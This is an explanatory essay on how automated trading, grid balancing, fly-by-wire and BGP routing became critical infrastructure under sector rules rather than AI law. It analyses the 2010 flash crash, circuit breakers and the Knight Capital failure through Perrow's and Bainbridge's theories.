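# How trading, power, flight and network automation became critical infrastructure without being governed as AI

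## The systems in question and what governing them as AI would mean

Embedded automation is software that is built into a larger system and senses, decides and acts within a fixed task, usually without a person approving each action. Such software trades shares, balances power grids, moves the control surfaces of airliners and routes internet traffic. The four systems it runs in all count as critical infrastructure, meaning that their failure would quickly endanger lives, public order or the economy. By 2006 it was in use in all four, more than a decade before legislatures began to regulate artificial intelligence by name.

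Trading algorithms decide what to buy or sell, when and at what price. *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) puts the fastest trades at about 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Grid control software decides how much power generators should add or hold back. Devices on single generators react in milliseconds to seconds, and a central program recalculates the regional imbalance at least every six seconds, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid. Flight control computers decide how far each surface on the wings and tail should move to carry out a command from the pilot or autopilot. In one manufacturer's newest models, the interval between their signals is a few milliseconds, according to IMPO's *Fly-By-Wire Controls Prepped for Electric Flight*. Internet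 routers decide which neighbouring network should carry traffic onward. According to measurements in CircleID's *How a Routing Prefix Travels Through the Internet*, a new route becomes visible to half the internet within ten seconds, while a withdrawn one takes about two minutes to disappear.

A person needs 150 to 200 milliseconds to react to a simple light or sound, which is too slow to approve each trade or each movement of an aircraft's tail surface. In routing, the obstacle is the number of decisions. An engineer would have time to look at one route in two minutes, but some 70,000 networks now exchange close to a million routes, according to Huston's *The Border Gateway Protocol, 25 years on*.

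### Loops, and loops that meet

A control loop repeatedly measures, computes and acts, and each action changes the next measurement. A thermostat is one of the simplest examples. It reads 19 degrees, compares that with a setting of 20 and switches on the heater, which warms the room and raises the next reading. This requires no learning, or anything people would normally call intelligence.

If someone adds an air conditioner to the same room, with its own thermostat set to 19, the heater warms the room, the air conditioner cools it, and the heater starts again. Each device works as its maker intended, and an inspector who tested either one alone would pass it, because the fault occurs only when the two run together.

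Grid engineers ran into a version of this long ago and dealt with it in a formula. Separate operators each run a loop over their own territory, inside one connected grid. Suppose a power station fails in one territory. Frequency drops across the whole grid, and generators next door automatically push out more power, which flows over the border to help. The neighbour's central program now registers more power leaving than the schedule allows. If it corrected for that alone, it would order its generators back down and undo the help. So the program works instead from a quantity called area control error, or ACE, which (leaving out small corrections for faulty meters and drifting clocks) is

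ACE = (actual outflow − scheduled outflow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the help that the territory is expected to give the rest of the grid, and by convention it is negative. In NERC's worked example, B is −50 megawatts per tenth of a hertz. If frequency falls by a tenth of a hertz, the generators send out an extra 50 megawatts. The first term is then +50 and the second is −50, so ACE is zero and the program does not adjust the generators. This works because somebody considered all the loops together. Even so, NERC warns that very fast equipment can "bounce" in opposite directions.

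Nobody holds that position for internet routing. Each router chooses its own paths, and Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues found in *Experimental Study of Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* that after a fault routers could need several minutes to reach a consistent picture of the network, while telephone switches recovered in milliseconds. Network operators try to speed up their own part by shortening a timer that limits how often a router sends updates. *There's something about MRAI*, a mathematical study of that timer, proves that this can slow the network down instead. The time to settle grows linearly when every router uses the same timer setting, but both that time and the number of messages can grow exponentially when the settings differ. This is a worst case, and the two minutes that CircleID reports suggest that the real internet stays well away from it. But an operator cannot tell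 from its own routers alone how close the internet is to that worst case.

### Perrow's normal accidents

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such interactions. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts technologies along two dimensions. The first runs from linear to complex. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see directly. The second runs from loose to tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure reaches others before people can intervene, because the process allows no delay, no slack and few substitutes.

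A system can be tightly coupled without being complex, or complex without being tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, but anyone can understand how it fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. The accidents Perrow described need both properties, so that two or more small failures combine, defeat the safeguards and spread. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Adding alarms and backups may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

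Perrow took some care not to stretch the theory too far. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, lists aircraft and financial systems among the vulnerable technologies, but it classes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger shuttle as avoidable accidents rather than normal ones, because they resulted from large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. A disaster in a complicated system is therefore not automatically evidence for the theory. Perrow also conceded that the year-2000 computer bug had gone better than the theory might have suggested. Some cash machines and power plants failed, but the failures did not spread, and he wrote that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought".

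The main reply comes from engineers. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two dimensions but call his conclusion "overly pessimistic". They argue that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also simplify a design or decouple its parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors, restricts what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. They use the same example against a rival school, high-reliability theory, whose researchers had cited air traffic control and power grid management as proof that good organisations can run tightly coupled systems safely. Dulac and colleagues reply that those systems were never tightly coupled.

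That seems right for air traffic, and Perrow's own account of it is much the same. It is less well supported for grids. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) applies Perrow's dimensions to the power grid and notes that a disturbance in Atlanta can show up in frequency measurements in Albany, although the coupling loosens when demand is low and one power station can replace another.

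Slack also costs money, so people are tempted to use it up. In *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum Operations* (1997), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, cut the minimum vertical distance between aircraft at cruising altitudes from 2,000 feet to 1,000, reasoning that modern equipment could hold an altitude more precisely. This may well have been a good trade, since it let more aircraft use the same airspace, but it also made the traffic depend on the equipment in a way it had not before. Perrow's theory is much more useful as a list of things to look for in a particular failure than as a forecast. The forecast is hard to refute, since an accident that is inevitable but rare can always be said to be still to come.

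### Bainbridge's ironies

Perrow's operators are baffled by the machine in front of them. A year earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained how automation contributes to that confusion. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, so the person ends up with the hardest tasks, in no particular order and often with little support.

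The worst of these is the handover, when automation stops and a person must take control. Manual skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic process may in practice be a beginner. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is currently doing, which people who control it by hand build up over time. Some used to arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get it. Automation usually stops because something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than normal. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

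Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. People also cannot check in real time whether a computer is deciding correctly if it was installed because it decides faster and better than they do. The most reliable automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

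Bainbridge's argument drew on other people's experiments, mostly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the cockpit. Baxter and Cartlidge extend it to trading, where a system taking 10 microseconds per trade can complete some 15,000 trades before its supervisor reacts to a warning light. The argument also applies to the power grid. NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0 — Automatic Generation Control* (2005) required operators to run the central balancing program continuously, and to control generation by hand if it failed. The first requirement keeps operators out of practice for the second. The argument has less force for tasks that people never did, such as adjusting a turbine within milliseconds.

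### When the systems became indispensable

No official date marks when a technology becomes indispensable, but a fair test is when people gave up the manual alternative or had to use the automatic one to take part. The dates this test gives are approximate and surprisingly far apart.

Electricity networks were automated first. Bainbridge quotes a 1975 text that already treats them as a standard example of high automation. In aviation the turning point was fly-by-wire, in which computers and electrical signals replace the cables and rods between the cockpit and the control surfaces. Every Airbus type since the A320 has used it, according to Airbus' *Safety innovation #1* (2022), and the generation of airliners that several makers built around it had made more than 200 million flights by the end of 2021. NASA, which pioneered the digital version on an F-8 jet, describes it as something passengers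 never see.

Routing depends on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. *The Two-Napkin Protocol* (Jabloner, 2015) describes how two engineers, Kirk Lougheed of Cisco and Yakov Rekhter of IBM, sketched it over lunch at a conference. According to Boston University, it was meant as a quick fix. The version adopted in 1994 served about 1,000 networks. Huston describes several failed attempts to find a successor to BGP.

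Share trading was the last of these systems to be automated, and it changed the fastest. People did most of the trading on the New York Stock Exchange by hand until October 2006. The exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010).

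| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Engineers already describe power networks as highly automated (Bainbridge) |
| 1986 | Deregulation starts the London Stock Exchange's move from trading floor to screens (Baxter and Cartlidge) |
| 1988 | Airbus introduces the fly-by-wire A320 (Airbus) |
| 1994 | Networks adopt BGP-4, the version still in use (Huston) |
| January 2005 | The FAA brings the 1,000-foot spacing, and its equipment requirements, to US domestic airspace |
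| April 2005 | NERC's standard for continuous automatic generation control takes effect (NERC) |
| October 2006 | The New York Stock Exchange begins to offer fully automated access to its quotes (SEC) |
| 2020 | An Illinois law on AI analysis of video job interviews, among the first to regulate AI by name, takes effect |
| 2024 | The EU AI Act, the first broad AI law, enters into force |

By the last of these dates, most people who argued about AI were thinking of a different kind of software. A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. An AI agent is a foundation model that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Like the older systems, an agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. But it doesn't meet the definition of embedded automation, because its task isn't fixed in advance.

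### Three claims in one

The idea that these systems became critical infrastructure without being governed as AI combines three claims, and some are better supported than others.

The first claim is that the systems became critical without anyone deciding that they should. This fits BGP almost perfectly, but it doesn't fit trading. The SEC called its Regulation NMS of 2005 "an important impetus" for the New York exchange's change, because the rule withdrew protection from slow, manual price quotes. In aviation, the FAA chose to require altitude-control equipment at the busiest cruising altitudes, and AVweb's *FAA Issues Advance Notice Of RVSM Changes* lists the aims as more airspace capacity and better fuel efficiency. So people did make decisions, but these were about prices, fuel and airspace capacity. It is harder to establish whether anyone also considered the dependence that would follow.

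The second claim, that nobody governed the systems at all, is false for aviation and partly false elsewhere. The FAA had to approve both aircraft and operator before a flight could use the tighter spacing, and makers of aviation software already worked to a recognised standard, DO-178B. The grid had NERC's standards, although in 2005 these did not yet have the force of federal law. Exchanges had to file their proposed rule changes with the SEC, but the SEC was only proposing risk controls for brokers who give traders direct access to the market in January 2010. By then, as SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said in *Statement on Market Structure Concept Release Before the Commission Open Meeting* (2010), trading had sped up "from seconds to milliseconds to microseconds". The claim is closest to true for routing, because BGP's designers included no check on whether an announced route was true.

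The third claim is that governments and industries did govern these systems, but through sector rules rather than AI-specific scrutiny. Sector rules apply to a system because of its industry, whatever technique it uses. AI-specific scrutiny means rules, reviews or incident reporting that apply because the system counts as AI. NERC's standard would bind a grid operator in the same way whether the balancing program used simple arithmetic or a neural network. A regulator who governed the program as AI would first have to decide whether it met the legal definition of AI. If it did, the same duties might cover a balancing program, a flight computer and a trading algorithm, and reports of a failure in one industry might reach the people responsible for systems in the others.

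That could be a real gain. It could also miss the point, since even simple thermostats can work against each other, and neither Perrow's argument nor Bainbridge's depends on how sophisticated the software is. The third claim could be true and still give no cause for regret, if the sector rules worked.

The line between the two kinds of rule is not always sharp. In 2018 Congress ordered a review of the risks and benefits of algorithmic trading because software was making the trades. A review ordered for that reason is very nearly AI-specific scrutiny, but Congress assigned it to the securities regulator. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) presents evidence that such trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, and that some types might make periods of stress worse.

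## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in about four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of the loss in the next fifteen. No news explained either movement. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in its steepest one-hour decline ever (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, investigated together, and their staffs released their findings on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). People still disagree about what started the fall, but it is less disputed that the interaction of trading programs, which mostly did what their owners wanted, made it so fast and so deep.

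### Order books, futures and the traders in between

An exchange keeps an order book for each thing it trades, which lists by price the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the highest bidders want 100 contracts at 1,100 points and the next highest want 300 at 1,099.75. Someone who sells 350 at once, at whatever price is available, gets 1,100 for the first 100 and 1,099.75 for the rest. How far a sale moves the price therefore depends on how many buy orders are waiting. Traders call this supply of waiting orders depth or liquidity, and it can vanish quickly because traders can withdraw their orders at any time.

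A futures contract sets the price now for a deal that settles later. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and settles in cash at $50 per index point, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (2017). A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to insure against a fall in the market. If the index then drops 50 points, the fund gains $2,500 on each contract, which offsets some of the loss on its shares. In May 2010 one contract represented roughly $55,000 of shares. E-minis trade only on one electronic exchange, run by CME Group in Chicago.

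Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment. A market maker buys from people who want to sell now and resells a little later at a slightly higher price. It does not want to own the contracts, so it keeps its holdings small. A high-frequency trader uses very fast software to buy and sell in much larger numbers, and also avoids holding much for long. Nobody in the E-mini market was obliged to keep buying when prices fell.

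Arbitrageurs tightly couple this market to others. They buy E-minis and sell the shares in the index when E-minis become cheaper than the shares. Often they sell SPY instead, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds those shares and trades like a share. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange shifted 7 to 8 milliseconds after a price change in Chicago.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

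Investors started the day worried that a European government might default. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the Dow was down about 2.5%. The value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had fallen from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

At 2:32 p.m. Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order "large but basically unremarkable". The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in about twenty minutes. When the company had executed an earlier order of at least this size, partly by hand and partly through programs that also considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts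 took more than five hours.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally keep. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while the Waddell & Reed program and others were also selling, and the price dropped 3%. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold SPY, which also fell 3%.

In the worst 14 seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but finished with only about 200 more than they had started with. They were mostly selling to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

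At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If a cascade would move the E-mini more than six index points, the exchange pauses trading. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The Waddell & Reed program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, kept selling until 2:51, as the price recovered.

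The worst minutes for many individual shares came after the E-mini had started to recover. Some firms' trading systems shut down, as programmed, because prices had moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real or a data error, and whether the exchanges would later cancel the day's trades. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. This was the kind of handover from automation to people that Bainbridge described, and the people taking over had very little idea what was happening. Those who went back to trading by hand could manage only a few shares each.

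With most real buyers gone, sell orders met "stub quotes", prices far from market value that market makers had entered only because they had to quote something. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the close but let smaller deviations stand, so an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

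### How selling sped up selling

The economist Donald Marron, in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), singles out the 9% rule. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, and its own sales added to that volume.

A deliberately simplified model shows when this gets out of hand. Let V0 be the number of contracts that everyone would trade in a minute without the program. Let m be the total trading that each contract sold by the program sets off, counting the sale itself. If the buyer keeps the contract, m is 1. If the buyer resells it to someone who resells it again, m is 3. Then

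sales next minute = 0.09 × (V0 + m × sales this minute)

Each contract sold now adds 0.09 × m contracts to the next minute's sales. While that number is below 1, the additions shrink and sales level off at 0.09 × V0 / (1 − 0.09 × m). Once m exceeds about 11 there is no ceiling. With V0 at 10,000 contracts, the program sells 900 in its first minute in every case, and then:

| m | Extra sales next minute per contract sold now | Sales in the tenth minute | Eventual ceiling per minute |
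|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1,636 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 5,862 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 13,038 | none |

The step from 10 to 12 is small, and nobody running the program could have predicted it, because m depends on what other people's software does with the contracts. The real m must have changed from second to second. The hot-potato trading suggests that m could briefly have been high, but it isn't a measure of m, because many of those contracts came from other sellers. The model also leaves out price, as the program did. A price limit would have broken the loop by stopping the program's sales once the price fell below the limit.

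### Sixteen fast accounts

High-frequency traders were the obvious suspects, and Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data on them. They obtained through the CFTC a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the more than 15,000 accounts that bought and sold. They classified accounts that traded a lot but held little as intermediaries, using only the three days before the crash so that behaviour during the crash could not affect the classification. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. On an average day before the crash, the High Frequency Traders did about 34% of all trading.

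The intermediaries' combined net holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. The fast accounts' holdings peaked at about 4,000 and the market makers' at 1,500. The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in holdings with changes in price. While prices collapsed, this relationship changed for the market makers but stayed statistically much the same for the fast accounts as on the three ordinary days.

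The fast accounts' trading could still do harm even if its pattern was unchanged. On ordinary days they did about 34% of the selling into waiting buy orders, but 55% of it for the last 100 contracts before the best bid dropped. They normally sold to the last remaining buyers at a price just before it fell. The study also covers only completed trades, so it can't show whether the same firms withdrew offers to buy before anyone could accept them.

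Still, the finding helps to explain how normal behaviour could produce a crash. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those building up positions bought about 50,000, leaving 30,000 for others to buy. That was five times the most that all the intermediaries together ever held, so they would have had to behave abnormally to absorb it. Instead they bought a little and resold it, as they usually did. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the excess, and the arbitrageurs sold shares to match, which moved the selling pressure to New York. Other firms' programs shut down automatically when prices moved in ways they weren't designed to handle.

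Each of these rules protects the firm that uses it. A limit on holdings keeps a trading firm solvent, and a program that shuts down on strange data avoids ruinous mistakes. The trouble came from running the rules together, and even simple rules could cause it. The one at the centre of the official account set the rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume.

### Was it really the big order?

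CME Group, which owns the exchange, thought the regulators had blamed the wrong party. According to CME Group (2010), the big seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group also said its systems had worked as designed throughout. It had an interest in saying so, since the official account placed the start of the crash on its exchange, but its figures weaken the case that the order alone caused the crash.

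The first figure is compatible with the feedback explanation. A program that looks back one minute falls behind when trading accelerates. If volume doubles within a minute, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new. But the figure also means that others did more than 95% of the selling in the worst minutes. The second figure is harder to reconcile with the feedback explanation. The program sold 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes of decline and about 40,000 in the six minutes that followed, so it sold faster while the price was rising, and its sales did great damage only while buyers were scarce.

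The program accounted for 35,000 of the sellers' 80,000 contracts. Without it, the sellers would have offered 45,000, fewer than the 50,000 that investors were buying. This makes it hard to dismiss the order as incidental, but it doesn't prove that the order caused the crash, because some of those buyers might have stayed away if the market had been calmer and prices higher.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Normally a large seller in one market reaches buyers in all of them, because arbitrageurs buy from the seller and resell elsewhere. When arbitrage stops, the seller has only local buyers. Menkveld (2017) reports in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that prices for the same thing began to differ between markets seconds before they plunged, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares that crashed most heavily. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning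 Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that selling into a cut-off market cost the large seller, Waddell & Reed, between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which would make the firm a victim of the crash as well as a possible cause.

The abstract of their journal article, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes the evidence as "suggestive", which seems fair. They date the breakdown between the E-mini and SPY to about 2:44:27, when the E-mini had already been falling steeply for more than two minutes, so the breakdown could explain why the last minute was so bad but hardly how the fall began. Aldrich and colleagues found that the two markets were still reacting to each other normally until the pause. They conjecture that arbitrageurs had bought so many E-minis as prices fell that they reached the limits set by the firms guaranteeing their trades. If so, arbitrage and market making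 failed for much the same reason: the traders who normally absorb an imbalance could not take on larger positions.

Prosecutors later identified a suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London and used software for spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program placed four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the best selling price and moved them whenever the market moved, so that almost nobody could accept them. On 6 May it changed these orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts from them traded. They made up 20 to 29% of all waiting sell orders before the program cancelled them at 2:40.

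Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, admitted to contributing to the imbalance in the order book that day, and had to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of prison, after what prosecutors called "extraordinary cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

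Sarao's guilt is settled, but the evidence that he caused the crash is weak. He manipulated the E-mini on at least eleven other days without a crash, and his orders were gone before the steep fall began. Aldrich and colleagues used data from 34 trading days to estimate how the price changes when someone adds 2,400 sell orders at the depth Sarao typically used. The effect over the next five seconds was at most 0.0135 basis points, while the price fell about 500 basis points in the crash (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). An average over mostly calm days could miss an unusual reaction on a volatile one, and they concede that they can't rule out that some programs responded to orders so deep in the order book. They call it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash and find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

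They also note that every explanation of the crash, including theirs, is limited because nobody can rerun the afternoon's trading and outside researchers have no access to the trading programs' specifications. Kirilenko and colleagues could see what each trading account did, but had to infer the rules behind its trades.

### Circuit breakers and how they have performed

The regulators concluded from the five-second pause that halting trading can work. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that pauses activity when a measurement crosses a set limit. US markets already had market-wide circuit breakers, but the fall on 6 May did not trigger them, and individual shares had none that applied across all exchanges.

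Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the pause explains the whole recovery, even though the E-mini turned almost at once. After the pause, SPY orders on Nasdaq stopped responding to the E-mini until about 2:55, and the largest price gaps between the two came during the rebound. During the fall, reports of SPY trades had reached the market with growing delays. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the reports began to carry a late label. The researchers offer this as a tentative explanation, and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

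The SEC responded quickly. From 10 June 2010, trading in any S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes across US markets if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. In September the exchanges extended the rule to the Russell 1000, a broader index, and to some ETFs. But a pause began only after somebody had traded at the bad price, so on 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains. It forbids trades outside a band around a share's recent price, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band.

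Circuit breakers are a very pure example of sector rules because they respond only to price, regardless of who or what moved it. They therefore do nothing to improve the trading programs. Regulators left that to separate controls on trading firms.

Limit up-limit down faced its first severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. It halted trading 1,278 times that morning. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* estimates that about 85% of the halts were in ETFs. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 327 affected funds, an average of about three halts each, so one pause was evidently not enough to settle the price for many of them.

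Another safeguard was part of the reason. Measures meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off kept nearly half of the shares that ETFs held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its shares, but they had no current prices for many of those shares. ETF prices dropped and set off the halts. This fits Perrow's warning about safeguards, because a measure to protect shares helped to destabilise the funds that held them. The delayed openings can't be the full explanation, since InvestmentNews also mentions extreme swings in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, whose shares do not open on the New York exchange.

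The fund industry's trade association, ICI, argued that the halts had worked and that the fault lay in the trading rules around them, rather than in the design of ETFs. ICI had an interest in defending the funds, but the heads of two exchange groups agreed. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) also credits the bands with acting to stop the trouble from spreading, and blames inconsistencies in when and how the exchanges responded. The exchanges spent the following year working on common procedures. The 2012 rule prevented a large-scale repeat of the one-cent trades, but its designers had given less thought to restarting trading than to stopping it.

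Several later flash crashes happened in markets that limit up-limit down does not cover, because it applies only to US-listed shares and funds. They hit US government bonds on 15 October 2014, the pound on 7 October 2016, and the Nordic exchanges in 2022, where a mistaken order set off the crash. The market-wide circuit breakers, which the SEC had revised in 2012, stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes on four separate days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. Prices were falling for a real reason, so the pauses could give people time to think but could not bring prices back, whereas the pause in 2010 may have done so.

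## Knight Capital and the rules written for trading algorithms

Pausing a market does not stop one firm's software from sending bad orders. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers with a direct connection to an exchange to check orders before sending them. The rule had applied for about a year when a faulty order router cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. Knight's loss came from one program inside one firm, which ought to be much easier to prevent than the interaction between many firms' programs that caused the 2010 crash.

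### 45 minutes at Knight Capital

A router like Knight's splits a customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders and sends them to exchanges that have shares available. Something has to count the completed trades so that the router stops when it has filled the parent order.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault went back nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was full. Knight was no longer using the function and did not retest it.

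In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which would start on 1 August. The programmers intended to delete the old Power Peg function. They reused its flag, a marker on an order that had once switched Power Peg on, to switch on the new function. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required such a check.

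On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders and kept sending them because it had no working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to the router.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. The trading also affected other investors, as prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks while Knight made over half of all trades in them.

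Some flagged orders for pre-market trading had already run into the fault. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that could have warned them, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The staff then had to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, since undoing the latest change is usually sensible. This left the old code on all eight servers, and more orders activated Power Peg. Bainbridge's point about handovers applies here, and Knight had made this handover harder by having no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

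Several small errors had to combine to cause the failure at Knight, much as in Perrow's theory. But the SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it, which puts it closer to the accidents Perrow classed as avoidable.

### Why the market access rule did not prevent it

As written, the rule covered this failure almost exactly. It required controls "reasonably designed" to stop mistaken or duplicate orders and any order that would exceed the firm's preset capital limit. The firm had to describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive had to certify them every year.

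Knight checked orders before they reached its router but had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A cap on prices did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. The screen that showed the firm's positions did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from.

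Reviewers had missed all this because they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

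The SEC concluded that Knight had broken the rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying it. The $12 million penalty came in the agency's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). It was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can hardly have given firms much more reason to prevent such accidents. A rule like this has to make firms look for weaknesses before an accident, and at Knight it had mainly produced an inventory. It may have worked better at other firms, where any accidents it prevented would have left no record.

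### Two American attempts to go further

In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, short for "systems compliance and integrity". It requires exchanges, clearing houses and the larger alternative trading venues to test their systems, keep backups and report significant failures to the SEC, whatever technique the software uses. But it doesn't cover ordinary brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest brokers, but it dropped the proposal in 2025.

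The CFTC tried to regulate the automated traders themselves. Its Regulation AT, which the commissioners unanimously proposed in 2015, would have made certain firms register because of how they traded, even if they held no customers' money. It would also have required the trading firm, its broker and the exchange each to check every order. Under the most disputed provision, firms would have had to keep the source code of their trading strategies and let CFTC staff inspect it without a subpoena, as Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* explains. These duties depended on the use of algorithms, so although they covered only one industry, American regulators have rarely come closer to AI-specific scrutiny of trading.

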